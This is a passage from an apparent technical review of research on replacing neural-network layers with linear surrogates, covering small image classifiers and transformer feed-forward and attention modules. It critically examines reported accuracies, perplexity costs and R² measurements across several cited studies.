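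A later experiment makes the advantage look doubtful for polynomials. Kimura and Ohkubo (2026), in *Extraction of linearized models from pre-trained networks via knowledge distillation*, trained a network of the same design ten times from different random starting weights. Second-order surrogates averaged 93.96%. Third-order surrogates averaged 95.89% and the original networks 95.88%, both with standard deviations just under 0.2 points, so a third-order surrogate seems only to match the original. They didn't repeat the test with radial basis functions, where the advantage was larger. Refitting that surrogate on all 60,000 training images would show how much of its advantage comes from the filter.

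### Compressing the operator

Sugishita and colleagues then simplified the fitted matrix PK by keeping only its largest singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along different directions. With 21 to 120 dictionary functions, keeping about 10 of the 20 singular values left accuracy roughly unchanged. This suggests that only about ten combinations of the surrogate's 20 outputs matter, which is perhaps unsurprising in a classifier with ten classes. Dropping singular values leaves the dictionary unchanged, so the result doesn't show that the hidden layers are any closer to linear.

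Sugishita and colleagues also compared their surrogates with networks pruned by removing the smallest weights. Without retraining, the surrogates were more accurate whenever the compressed hidden layers had less than half the original number of parameters. At 20% to 40% of the original size, the surrogates reached about 80% accuracy, which the paper takes as evidence that a limited amount of nonlinearity can replace the hidden layers. But the purely linear surrogate scores 79.71% with only 21 × 20 = 420 parameters, about a quarter of the original 1,600 weights, so the nonlinear features seem to have contributed very little at that size.

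The compression experiment gave similar results on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images that are harder to classify than the digits. Sugishita and colleagues suggest that their conclusions don't depend on the dataset. The second experiment gives some support for this, but both datasets consist of small greyscale images in ten classes, and the network design was the same.

### How much the dictionary can do alone

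A rich dictionary might solve the task with little help from the network. Kimura and Ohkubo tested something close to this by replacing the first hidden layer's activations with 20 principal components of the pixels, the directions in which the images vary most. A third-order surrogate fitted by least squares still classified digits with 95.86% accuracy, so it hardly needed the features the first hidden layer had learned. They also trained a third-order model of the same components on the network's output probabilities mixed with the true labels, and it reached 96.77%, higher than the network it was meant to imitate.

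This limits what one can infer from the small drops in performance after replacement. A dictionary that can nearly solve the task could probably replace many different classifiers of similar accuracy, whatever their hidden layers do. How closely the surrogate matches the original network also depends on how well the original performs. When Kimura and Ohkubo used ResNet-18, a much larger image classifier, as the network to imitate, second-order models performed worse than it did on both digits and clothing.

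If the features can be anything at all, linearity stops being a restriction. Berman, Hallak and Shocher (2025), in *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?*, place a matrix A between two invertible neural networks:

f(x) = g_y⁻¹(A g_x(x))

The function f is exactly linear if we redefine addition and scaling through g_x for the inputs and through g_y for the outputs. Berman and colleagues prove that functions of this form can fit any finite training set as closely as one likes. They also show that, for a single fixed function, the two networks can absorb almost everything in A, leaving only a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. The matrix then does little more than set the rank of f, and the networks compute everything else. We therefore learn almost nothing about a layer from the existence of a linear map between some features. Such a map is informative when the features are simple and the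 researcher fixes them in advance, as with second-order polynomials. It is harder to interpret when extra trained layers help produce the features, as in the single-layer experiment by Aswani and colleagues, which uses delay coordinates (several successive states stacked into one vector).

A result for a whole stack of layers also doesn't necessarily apply to each layer in it. Suppose one layer turns a number x into max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), and the next subtracts the second from the first, adds 10 and applies a ReLU. For every x above −10, the pair outputs x + 10, which is linear in x, even though both units in the first layer bend at zero. In the digit classifier, the 15.91 points lost with the linear surrogate could come from one strongly nonlinear layer or from smaller contributions by all four.

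## Replacing one layer at a time in small classifiers

To find out which layers need their nonlinearity, researchers have to replace them one at a time. Aswani and colleagues did this in two small perceptrons. One is the handwritten-digit classifier, trained on the standard MNIST dataset. The other solves a task called Yin-Yang, which is to determine from a point's two coordinates which half of the yin-yang symbol it lies in. The border between the halves is curved, so no straight line separates them.

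The Yin-Yang network has layers of 8, 6, 4 and 3 units, each with a ReLU, followed by an output layer that produces two scores. Aswani and colleagues call the 6-, 4- and 3-unit layers hidden layers 1, 2 and 3. They never replaced the 8-unit layer, which takes the coordinates as input, or the output layer.

### Turning a layer into a sequence

They used dynamic mode decomposition, which fits a matrix to a sequence of states. A layer provides only one step, from its input to its output, so they added layers to the network to lengthen the sequence. One example is hidden layer 1 of the Yin-Yang network.

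All states in a sequence need the same number of entries, but this layer receives eight numbers and outputs six. Aswani and colleagues therefore append −1 twice to the output. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the padding can't be mistaken for an activation.

They then insert ten new layers directly before the target layer, each with eight inputs, eight outputs and a ReLU. They freeze the original weights and train the new layers until the target layer's output is nearly the same as it was before the insertion. Each example run through the longer network yields 12 states: the activations that originally entered the target layer, the outputs of the ten inserted layers, and the padded output of the target layer.

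The next step is to stack successive states into longer vectors, known as delay coordinates. The delay parameter h is the number of states in a stack. With h = 10, the states s₁ to s₁₂ give three stacks:

(s₁, …, s₁₀), (s₂, …, s₁₁), (s₃, …, s₁₂)

These stacks form the columns of a Hankel matrix, in which the same states recur along the diagonals. Dynamic mode decomposition fits a single matrix that turns each stack into the next. For a new example, the fitted model forecasts the twelfth state from the first 11, and this forecast replaces the target layer's output.

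*The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (2023) describes the delay method as essentially extended dynamic mode decomposition with the delayed states as its dictionary. It is usually used to make up for missing measurements, and *Time-Delay Observables for Koopman* (2018) calls it a classic technique for partially observed systems. For example, it takes two photographs in quick succession to show which way a pendulum is swinging. A perceptron layer has no hidden variables of this kind, because its input completely determines its output, so if delays improve the forecast, they must do so in some other way.

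### Accuracy by layer

The original Yin-Yang network classified 98.4% of 1,000 test points correctly, and the original digit network classified 97.20% of the test images correctly. The table gives the results for h = 10, with 1,000 recorded sequences for Yin-Yang and 500 for the digits. The last column shows how much accuracy the networks had lost with the ten extra layers in place, before any layer was replaced.

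| Task | Hidden layer | Accuracy after replacement | Replacement cost (points) | Part due to the inserted layers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin-Yang | 1 | 91.3% | 7.1 | about 0 |
| Yin-Yang | 2 | 75.8% | 22.6 | about 0 |
| Yin-Yang | 3 | 97.3% | 1.1 | about 0 |
| MNIST | 1 | 92.04% | 5.16 | 0.57 |
| MNIST | 2 | 94.81% | 2.39 | 0.49 |
| MNIST | 3 | 95.80% | 1.40 | 0.38 |

For the digits, the forecast alone therefore causes drops of 4.59, 1.90 and 1.02 points. The correction does not change the order of the layers, but it removes more than a quarter of the drop for hidden layer 3.

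Replacing the last hidden layer reduces performance the least in both networks. The largest drop comes from replacing the second hidden layer in the Yin-Yang network and the first in the digit network. If a larger drop indicates a more complex transformation, as Aswani and colleagues hypothesize, the Yin-Yang network's second hidden layer performs the most complex one and its third the simplest. They are more tentative about the digit network, suggesting only that the success at the last hidden layer may reflect something about how networks process data.

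### The nonlinearity in the inserted layers

The forecast is linear in the states it receives, but ten of those states are outputs of trained ReLU layers, which must still run every time the altered network classifies an example. If the digit network has the widths listed in the paper's appendix, those layers contain 20 times as many weights as the layer the forecast replaces.

The inserted layers could also do the target layer's nonlinear computation themselves. Suppose the target layer receives two non-negative numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs the nonlinear function max(x₁ − x₂, 0). The first inserted layer could output max(x₁ − x₂, 0) followed by a zero, and the other nine could pass both numbers on unchanged. The target layer would then subtract zero from a non-negative number, so its output would be the same as without the inserted layers, as the training objective requires. A forecast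 that copies the first number would now be perfect, even though the target layer is no more linear on its original inputs than before.

Training could have led to something like this in the two networks, though whether it did is unknown. A small drop therefore doesn't show that the target layer is close to linear, or that the network can do without the layer's nonlinearity. The experiment measures how well a linear map can predict a layer's output from ten nonlinear layers trained to preserve that output. Aswani and colleagues don't report the obvious control, a plain least-squares surrogate fitted to the layer's original inputs and outputs.

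A follow-up, *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics* (Aswani and Jabari, 2026), uses an autoencoder instead of inserted layers. One trained network maps the activations into a new space, where the operator is linear, and a second maps the result back. The same objection applies, since these networks can supply whatever nonlinearity the operator lacks.

### Without delays, the order reverses

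With h = 1 there is no stacking, and accuracy on the digits is 66.66% when the forecast replaces hidden layer 1 and 28.22% when it replaces hidden layer 3, the last hidden layer. At h = 10, replacing the last hidden layer lowered accuracy the least. If the drop in accuracy measured the complexity of a layer's transformation, changing h should not reverse the order of the layers.

Without stacking (h = 1), the same matrix has to describe all 11 steps of the sequence, and only the last step involves the target layer. This setting therefore doesn't provide the missing control, a plain linear surrogate. In the appendix's version of the digit network, hidden layer 3 reduces 64 numbers to 32, so the matrix has to keep 32 entries at ordinary activation values for ten steps and then turn them all into −1 at the eleventh, which a single matrix is unlikely to do well.

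There is another reason to think that the 28.22% accuracy is weak evidence of what hidden layer 3 contributes. A plain linear surrogate would combine with the output layer to form a single linear classifier of the activations entering hidden layer 3. Those activations should be easier to classify than raw pixels, from which linear classifiers already get about 92% of the digits right. A well-fitted linear surrogate would therefore almost certainly score far above 28%.

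Stacking leaves the matrix with much less to fit. At h = 10, it has to fit only two transitions within each example, and it can combine the activations of ten layers to do so. This seems enough to explain the large gains from delays without assuming that the layer is linear in any deeper sense.

Aswani and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence that delays linearize the layer. They plot the right singular vectors of the Hankel matrix, which show how the main patterns in the data vary from one stack to the next. The curves are noisy at h = 1 and become smooth waves at larger h, which they interpret as a sign that the system has become linear. But *Stochastic reduced-order Koopman model for turbulent flows* (2025) notes that the singular vectors of Hankel matrices approach Legendre polynomials for short delays and sine and cosine waves for long ones. Long delays should therefore produce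 smooth waves in general, so the waves are weak evidence about this layer.

The waves may also come from the way the data are arranged. Some of the plots use an h of 50 or 100, but each example provides only 12 states. Aswani and colleagues join the sequences of different examples end to end, so stacks of that length must contain several examples. The joined data cycle through the same 12 layers, which could produce waves by itself. The replacement experiments stop at h = 10, where a stack can fit inside one example. If those stacks also cross between examples, three quarters of them mix two examples.

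### How far to trust the ranking

In the digit network, the later layers need less data to fit. In the appendix's version, the inputs to hidden layers 1, 2 and 3 have 256, 128 and 64 entries. With ten states in a stack, the matrix for hidden layer 1 has 2,560 unknowns for every number it predicts, compared with 640 for hidden layer 3. If no stack crosses from one example to the next, the 500 examples provide 1,000 transitions between stacks, which is too few to determine the matrix for hidden layer 1 and barely enough for hidden layer 3.

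The results for hidden layer 1 suggest that the number of examples matters. In one of the paper's figures, accuracy at h = 10 rises from 83.24% with 50 examples to 90.21% with 500. Aswani and colleagues describe the benefit of more examples as levelling off, but this gain of about 7 points is larger than the 3.76-point difference between hidden layers 1 and 3 in the table. Much of that difference might disappear with a few thousand examples.

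Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The main text gives the widths of the digit network as 784, 256, 32, 16 and 10, while the appendix lists 784, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 10. For hidden layer 1 with 500 examples, one figure gives accuracies of 63.53% without delays and 90.21% with them, while others give 66.66% and 92.04% for what appear to be the same settings. The two accuracies with delays differ by 1.83 points, about two thirds of the difference between hidden layers 1 and 2. The accuracy of the original Yin-Yang network is 98.4% in the main text and 98.88% in the appendix. The higher value can't come from a single test on 1,000 points, since it would mean 988.8 correct answers. The abstract of the version published in 2026 gives the same main accuracies.

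The experiments also used only one trained network per task. The layers of a second network, trained from different random starting weights, might contribute differently, and nobody has checked this for these experiments. The 22.6-point drop in the Yin-Yang network is too large to be sampling error, but it may be peculiar to that network. For the digits, accuracy is less than a point higher after replacing hidden layer 3 than after replacing hidden layer 2. These two networks alone would be weak evidence that replacing the last hidden layer lowers accuracy least.

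### Removing the activation functions without refitting

A simpler experiment gives independent evidence. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Network Dynamics-Based Framework for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the paper by Lin, Feng and colleagues, tested trained digit classifiers with what they call the L-map. The L-map is the product of weight matrices that remains when every activation function beyond a chosen starting layer is replaced with the identity. Because each test linearizes everything after the starting layer, the method shows how early the network could become linear without losing accuracy, but not how much accuracy would be lost by replacing each layer separately.

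They compared the L-map with a map fitted by least squares from the starting layer's activations to the network's final scores. This fitted map is a linear surrogate for the rest of the network. It has no inserted layers or delays, so it avoids the main problem with the forecasts.

Their first network had a single hidden layer of 2,048 units with a tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. After training on 600 images, the network, the L-map, the fitted map and a separately trained linear network all had about the same accuracy. With more training images, the original network did best, followed by the linear network, the fitted map and the L-map. When they trained on all 60,000 images, the four had equal accuracy early in training, and the same separation appeared later, with the original network ahead. So the same architecture can rely on its nonlinearity or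 hardly use it, depending on the amount of training data and the length of training.

The results by depth come from ReLU networks with 22 hidden layers. Linearizing from an early layer lowers accuracy, but beyond a certain depth the L-map can replace all the remaining layers. Lin and colleagues place this threshold at about the depth where their networks reach their highest test accuracy, roughly eight layers. The fitted map can replace the remaining layers from an earlier layer than the L-map can. Lin and colleagues conclude that the classes become linearly separable (divisible by flat boundaries) before the layers become linear.

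According to Lin and colleagues, whether accuracy survives depends on whether units preserve order. A unit is order-preserving if ranking all the training images by its input gives the same order as ranking them by its output. Lin and colleagues count such a unit as effectively linear even if its activation function is curved. Several units together can change the order. For example, the difference tanh(z + 1) − tanh(z − 1) is largest at z = 0 and close to zero for large positive or negative z, so it picks out the images in the middle of the ranking, which no linear function of z can do. Lin and colleagues say that trained networks concentrate such order-changing units in the early layers and may have none in the last layers. When none are left, the L-map preserves accuracy because the remaining layers only strengthen existing distinctions.

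This account is plausible, but preserving order does not guarantee that the L-map works. A ReLU turns inputs of −10 and −1 into zero, whereas the identity passes both to the next layer, which adds them to its sums. The L-map preserves accuracy only if such negative inputs are rare, or if their effects cancel or are too small to change the label. Order-preservation in the late layers makes a linear replacement possible, perhaps with refitted weights, and this would help explain why the fitted map works from earlier layers.

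Two hidden layers are enough to classify all 60,000 training images correctly, so a network with 22 has many more than it needs. Lin and colleagues attribute the replaceable late layers to this redundancy, and they expect a network of the best size to have no redundant layers. The digit network of Aswani and colleagues also has more than two hidden layers, so some of its last layers may be redundant too.

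### Why the last hidden layer may be cheapest

One explanation is that the classes are already linearly separable when they reach the last hidden layer. A linear map can't make inseparable classes separable, so the earlier nonlinear layers must separate them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. If the output weights are the best possible after a training update, the update raises accuracy on the training data if and only if it makes the hidden layer's outputs more separable. Training therefore pushes a network to separate the classes before the output layer. In a deeper network, the classes can become separable several layers before the end.

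A linear surrogate for the last hidden layer merges with the output layer, so the altered network can't be more accurate than the best linear classifier of the activations entering that hidden layer. If that classifier reaches only 90% accuracy, a network with an original accuracy of 97.20% must lose at least 7.20 percentage points. The replacement can therefore preserve most of the accuracy only if a linear classifier can separate the classes nearly as well as the original network does. Even then, least squares may fail to find such a classifier. Kimura and Ohkubo point out that least squares is suited to predicting numerical values and can lose accuracy in classification, where only the label counts.

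The bound doesn't apply to the forecasts of Aswani and colleagues because they can use nonlinear features. Their 95.80% for hidden layer 3 is therefore not evidence that the digits were already separable at that point. Lin and colleagues provide better evidence because their fitted map is linear in its input activations.

Another explanation is that the later layers are narrower in both of Aswani and colleagues' networks, so a surrogate for a late layer has fewer outputs to reproduce and fewer weights to fit. This probably accounts for part of the pattern in the digit network, where there was little data for hidden layer 1. It doesn't explain the Yin-Yang results, where hidden layer 2 is narrower than hidden layer 1 but replacing it reduces performance three times as much. Data isn't scarce there either, since a stack has at most 80 entries and there are 1,000 examples. The late layers were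 also the replaceable ones in Lin and colleagues' deep networks, although the hidden layers there don't seem to narrow, since each network is described by a single width.

A layer's position could matter too. An error in an early layer passes through several more layers, each of which can magnify it. An error in the last hidden layer passes only through the output layer, and it changes the label only if it changes which score is highest. But later layers can also shrink an error, particularly if they pull examples of the same class together, in which case having more layers afterwards would reduce the damage from replacing an early layer. Like narrowing, a simple build-up of errors would make the damage fall steadily from hidden layer 1 to hidden layer 3, but in the Yin-Yang network it rises before it falls.

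Separation is the best supported of these explanations. It is also consistent with a large loss of accuracy when a middle layer is replaced, if most of the separating happens there. In the Yin-Yang network, hidden layer 2 may be the layer that straightens the curved border, but this is a guess, because Aswani and colleagues did not measure separability. Training a linear classifier on the inputs and outputs of each hidden layer would test it. If the guess is right, the classifier's accuracy should rise sharply from the inputs to the outputs of hidden layer 2, and hardly at all for hidden layer 3. Repeating the replacements in networks with equal widths would show how much of the pattern is due to narrowing.

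Late layers may be replaceable with little loss of accuracy only in small classifiers. In the language model Qwen2.5-3B, Kayal and Dashti found that the last layer, with an R² of about 0.73, was markedly less linear than the middle layers.

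## Replacing one layer at a time in transformers

The same transformer can look almost perfectly linear or strongly nonlinear, depending on what counts as a layer. The R² of about 0.73 for the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B describes the activations after the whole layer, including its attention module, its feed-forward block and the residual connections around both. Other researchers fit only the change that a layer makes to its input, or only the attention module or feed-forward block.

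### How residual connections raise measured linearity

Take a layer whose input is a single number x, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The layer adds a purely nonlinear change to it:

F(x) = 0.1 (x² − 1)/√2

The layer's change, F(x), has variance 0.01 and is uncorrelated with x, so the best line through it is flat and has an R² of 0. The full output, x + F(x), has variance 1.01. The line y = x accounts for 1.00 of that variance, so its R² is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, even though it captures none of F(x).

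Plain least squares leaves the same error in both fits, so in general:

1 − R²(x + F) = (1 − R²(F)) · Var(F) / Var(x + F)

If the change F(x) that a layer adds to its input x has a tenth of the output's standard deviation, a linear fit to the full output has an R² of at least 0.99, however nonlinear F is. The full output can also be harder to fit than the change. If F(x) is −x plus a small nonlinear term, the change is almost linear, but the output is only the nonlinear term.

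In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) compared the activations before and after each layer in text-generating transformers such as GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM. They centred both sets of activations, scaled each to a total squared length of 1, and found the matrix that best maps one to the other. Their score is 1 minus the remaining squared error. They present it as a generalization of Procrustes similarity, which allows only rotations and reflections, but the formula is the same as R² on the data used for fitting. The score was close to 1 in every model they tested, and they report 0.99 in the abstract.

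When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted each layer's input from its output, the score fell considerably. They attribute the original high scores partly to each layer's contribution being small compared with the activations already on the residual path. The one-number example works the same way, so the 0.99 is mainly evidence that a typical layer changes its input only a little, and it gives hardly any evidence about whether that change is linear. They also call the near-linearity exclusive to decoders (transformers that generate text from left to right), but they tested mostly decoders, so there is little evidence for that part of the claim.

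The same caution applies to their results on training. In all the models they followed through pretraining, the score for the full output gradually fell. By the formula above, this could happen simply because the layers learn to make larger changes. Their fine-tuning result is more informative because it concerns the change alone. When they fine-tuned seven models on four tasks, the linearity of the change rose in all 28 cases, by between 0.004 and 0.382. The network's design therefore doesn't fix a layer's linearity, which further training can shift substantially.

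Some layers change their input substantially. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) reports a test in which GPT-2 processed 512 random tokens. Across the first layer, the average length of the activation vectors grew by a factor of 10.92, and their new direction was almost unrelated to the old one. If the two directions are perpendicular, the original input makes up less than 1% of the squared length of the output. Copying the input would then reproduce almost none of the layer's output, so it could not explain a high R² there.

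### The cost of replacing each feed-forward block

Fitting the surrogate to the feed-forward block alone excludes the residual path and the normalization step just before the block from the measurement. The normalization step is nonlinear because it divides each activation vector by a measure of the vector's size. Balogh and Whipp both record the block's input after this step, so their surrogates have to approximate only the block.

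Balogh tested six models from two families, OpenAI's GPT-2 and the open research models Pythia. The table shows how much perplexity rises when a ridge surrogate fitted on 10,000 tokens replaces one feed-forward block. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Model | Layers tested | Original perplexity | Cheapest layer tested | Most expensive layer tested | Layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1–23 of 24 | 34.8 | +1.6% (layer 8) | +12.3% (layer 23) | not tested |
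| GPT-2 Large | all 36 | 30.6 | +0.38% (layer 5) | +3.7% (layer 31) | +1.77% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 45.1 | +8.6% (layer 5) | +117.9% (layer 2) | +16.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 29.5 | +3.1% (layer 12) | +28.6% (layer 6) | +9.5% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 23.2 | +7.4% (layer 6) | +31.7% (layer 2) | +27.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B | all 32 | 17.7 | +1.9% (layer 10) | +513.2% (layer 0) | +513.2% |

A given percentage rise in perplexity always means the same rise in average loss, whatever the original perplexity. A 1.6% rise adds about 0.016 to the loss per token, a 12.3% rise adds 0.116, and a 513% rise adds 1.81. In the last case, perplexity goes from 17.7 to about 109, so the model has lost most of its ability to predict text.

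Replacing a single layer degrades performance only slightly for most layers. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 degrades it by 1.6% to 2.5%. In Pythia-2.8B, the degradation is U-shaped across depth. It is below 4% for each of layers 7 to 15 and much larger for layers 0 to 2 and 28 to 31.

Some of Balogh's general claims go further than these results. Balogh writes that GPT-2 Medium's first layer is catastrophic to linearize, but didn't test layer 0 of that model. If "first" means layer 1, the claim is wrong, because the largest degradation among the layers tested was 12.3%, at layer 23. Balogh also writes that the pattern replicates exactly across model sizes, but linearizing layer 0 of GPT-2 Large degrades performance by only 1.77%. A third claim is that every model has middle layers that can be linearized with under 4% degradation. The smallest degradations measured in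 Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B were 8.6% and 7.4%, though Balogh tested only five or six layers in each, and linearizing others may do less damage.

Replacing a layer with a linear surrogate raises perplexity more in Pythia than in GPT-2. A shortage of fitting data doesn't explain the difference well. Pythia-160M has the narrowest activations of the six models and so the most tokens per unknown weight, about 13, yet the smallest increase among its tested layers is more than twice the largest in GPT-2 Large. Balogh attributes the difference to the order of computation. GPT-2 runs attention first and passes the result to the feed-forward block, whereas Pythia runs both on the same input, so the block has to do more by itself. This is plausible, but the two families also differ in how they encode position and in their training data. Running attention first evidently doesn't guarantee a small increase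 either. Llama models also use this order, and in Whipp's experiments replacing the first feed-forward block of the small model llama-160m raised perplexity by 76 points, from 41 to about 117.

The 513% for Pythia-2.8B may be partly an artefact of the fit. Pythia's feed-forward block runs in parallel with attention, and the model adds no position information to the embeddings, so the block in layer 0 receives only the embedding of the current token. Every occurrence of "the" gives it the same input. Ten thousand tokens of English probably contain two or three thousand distinct tokens, so the fit had roughly that many distinct inputs to determine the 2,561 unknowns for each output. A linear map with that many unknowns can match nearly all the recorded outputs and still be badly wrong for tokens missing from the sample.

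This might also explain the sharp threshold Balogh reports between Pythia-1B and Pythia-2.8B, though only if the sample contained enough distinct tokens to determine 2,049 unknowns but not 2,561. Counting the distinct tokens, or refitting on a much larger sample, would settle the question.

The layer-0 results also call for caution because the two papers disagree about one of them. In Pythia-160M, Balogh's 16.9% amounts to about 8 points of perplexity, while Whipp found a rise of 52 points. They roughly agree on layer 2 of the same model, at about 53 and 56 points.

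### How linear each feed-forward block is

Whipp measured R² directly for all twelve feed-forward blocks in each of three small models. GPT-2 (the smallest version) and Pythia-160m have the same width and depth, and both use GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU. The blocks of llama-160m multiply together two transformations of their input. Whipp also numbers the blocks from 0.

| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
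|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Linearity varies unevenly with depth, and the pattern differs between models. GPT-2 is least linear in the middle and becomes somewhat more linear at the end. Pythia-160m mostly becomes more linear with depth from block 4 on. In llama-160m, R² is high at both ends and low in between, except at block 3.

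Much of the jaggedness comes from a few isolated peaks. Each model has a block at position 2 or 3 with an R² of at least 0.96. Whipp found that the linear map needs only one direction to reach 90% of its R² in GPT-2's block 2 and Pythia's block 3, and puts llama's block 3 in the same group. In these blocks, a linear map predicts one high-variance output direction well, and that direction dominates R². The median R² over the individual outputs of GPT-2's block 2 is only 0.16.

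Pythia's block 0 is closer to linear than GPT-2's block 2, even though its overall R² is lower (0.92, against 0.996 in the table). Its median R² across individual outputs is 0.89, and the linear map needs 376 directions, so most of what the block computes is close to linear.

A model's profile changes little with the text. In Whipp's fits on *Moby-Dick* and the book of puzzles, each model's twelve values had correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 with its values on Wikipedia text. Perplexity also rose by similar amounts. Replacing llama-160m's block 0 raised it by 72 points on *Moby-Dick* and 76 on Wikipedia. Whipp fitted new surrogates for each text, so the check shows that the same blocks tend to be linear on different kinds of English prose. It didn't test whether a surrogate fitted on one text works on another.

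Whipp concludes that linearity is learned and not architectural, because GPT-2 and Pythia models of the same size and with the same activation function have very different linearity profiles. Size and activation function therefore can't fully explain the difference, but architecture still could, since the two models also differ in the order of attention and feed-forward computation and in how they encode position.

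In the smallest GPT-2, a relative of the models in which Balogh found middle layers that could be replaced with little loss of performance, R² in blocks 5 to 9 is between 0.22 and 0.40. These values are evidence against Balogh's view that the small losses show most feed-forward computation to be nearly linear. Balogh also suggests that a block can be highly nonlinear without making the layer as a whole very nonlinear if the block's output is small beside the residual path, which seems a better explanation.

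*Variance Is Not Importance* provides some support for this. In its experiment, the weights of one part of GPT-2 at a time were rounded so coarsely that the part stopped working. The effect on the model's predictions, measured as a KL divergence (0 means no change), was 1.1 for the feed-forward block in layer 0 but only 0.09 to 0.29 for those in layers 5 to 9, the same blocks that Whipp found least linear. GPT-2 seems to depend rather little on any one of these blocks, whether or not it is linear.

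How the profiles change in larger models is unclear. Whipp fitted linear surrogates to two feed-forward blocks of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and got an R² of only 0.04 to 0.07. For the median output, the surrogate did worse than a constant. Even so, replacing either block raised perplexity by only 3 to 5 points from a baseline of 19.8. TinyLlama's activations are nearly three times as wide as those of the other three models, so too little fitting data could explain part of the low R². Whipp treats the result only as an indication.

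### Whole layers in Mistral 7B

*Variance Is Not Importance* covers a much larger model, Mistral 7B, and fits the change made by the whole layer, with attention included. R² rises with depth:

| Layer | 0 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 31 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.93 |

In the paper's interpretation, early layers construct features nonlinearly and late layers refine them almost linearly. In GPT-2, by contrast, R² is about 0.95 at every depth.

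These values are not comparable with Whipp's. The fit keeps only the directions that hold 95% of the output's total size, so R² can't go much above 0.95 in any layer. GPT-2's profile therefore seems flat because every layer is near this limit, which would hide any differences between layers.

The formula also doesn't subtract the mean. If a layer adds nearly the same large vector at every position, a surrogate gets a high score just by reproducing that vector. For example, if the squared length of the average change is 19 times the variance around it, a surrogate that always predicts the average change has an R² of 0.95.

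The rise in Mistral 7B is harder to dismiss, but R² appears to have been measured on the same 8,192 tokens used for fitting. With 4,096 inputs, an unpenalized fit to that many tokens would reach an R² of about 0.5 even if the outputs were pure noise. The values for layers 0 and 5 are lower, presumably because the ridge penalty restricted the fit. A fixed penalty restricts a fit most when the inputs are small, and activations tend to grow with depth (about 110-fold from the embeddings to the final layer in the GPT-2 test with random tokens). If the penalty was the same in every layer, it could have caused part of the rise.

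Attention could also be a cause. The surrogate uses only the current position's input, so an early layer that takes a lot of information from other positions would have a low R² even if its feed-forward block were close to linear.

### Replacing attention

Erdogan and colleagues replaced attention modules with fitted linear surrogates and kept the feed-forward blocks. At each position, an attention module computes a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones, with weights that depend on the content. The surrogate receives only the position's own activations. It can capture whatever part of the module's output is predictable from them, including the average output, but it cannot bring in new information from other positions.

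The loss can be large even for an exactly linear module. If a module outputs half the current position's activations plus half the previous position's, and the two are independent with equal variance, the best linear surrogate that uses only the current position has an R² of 0.5.

In a real network the loss can be smaller, because the activations at a position already contain context that earlier layers collected. But replacing every attention module this way would make each prediction depend only on the current token and its position.

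To decide which modules to replace, Erdogan and colleagues use canonical correlations. They look for the combination of inputs and the combination of outputs that correlate most strongly, then for the next such pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. They prove that the correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … bound the surrogate's error:

1 − R² ≤ Σ (1 − ρᵢ²)

They then replace the modules that have the lowest bounds. The bound on the error is very loose. With 4,096 outputs and every ρᵢ² equal to 0.99, it is about 41, while 1 − R² can't exceed 1 for a least-squares fit. It can still be useful for ranking modules. However, Erdogan and colleagues fit the surrogate to the module's output alone but compute the correlations after adding the module's input back to that output. By the argument about residual connections, a module can therefore rank well because its contribution is small rather than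 because it is linear.

They tested the altered models on eight sets of multiple-choice and yes/no questions. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, next to the result of deleting the same number of attention modules. (The deletion method picks its modules by a different criterion.)

| Model | Attention modules replaced | Linear surrogates | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (32 modules, originally 70.2) | 4 | 70.1 | 70.0 |
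| | 8 | 70.0 | 69.4 |
| | 12 | 68.3 | 66.5 |
| | 16 | 58.8 | 52.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 modules, originally 70.2) | 4 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| | 8 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| | 12 | 69.1 | 67.9 |
| | 16 | 62.5 | 55.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (80 modules, originally 76.0) | 32 | 76.0 | 75.7 |
| | 48 | 71.3 | 70.4 |
| | 54 | 65.4 | 48.3 |

The standard error of these averages is about 0.4 points, so there is no clear difference between replacing attention and deleting it for up to eight modules in the smaller models, or 32 in the largest. The surrogates' success in that range is evidence that those modules contribute little to answering these questions, not that the modules are linear. With more modules replaced, the surrogates do clearly better than deletion, by 17 points for 54 modules of the 70-billion-parameter model, so there they must be reproducing something useful.

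Nearly all the chosen modules are in the second half of the network. When 16 modules are replaced in Mistral-7B, they are the last 16, so no information passes between positions after the halfway point, and any context the model uses has to be in place by then. A simpler ranking, by the angle between a module's input and its output, picks the same 16. When fewer are replaced, the two rankings give averages within 0.6 points of each other.

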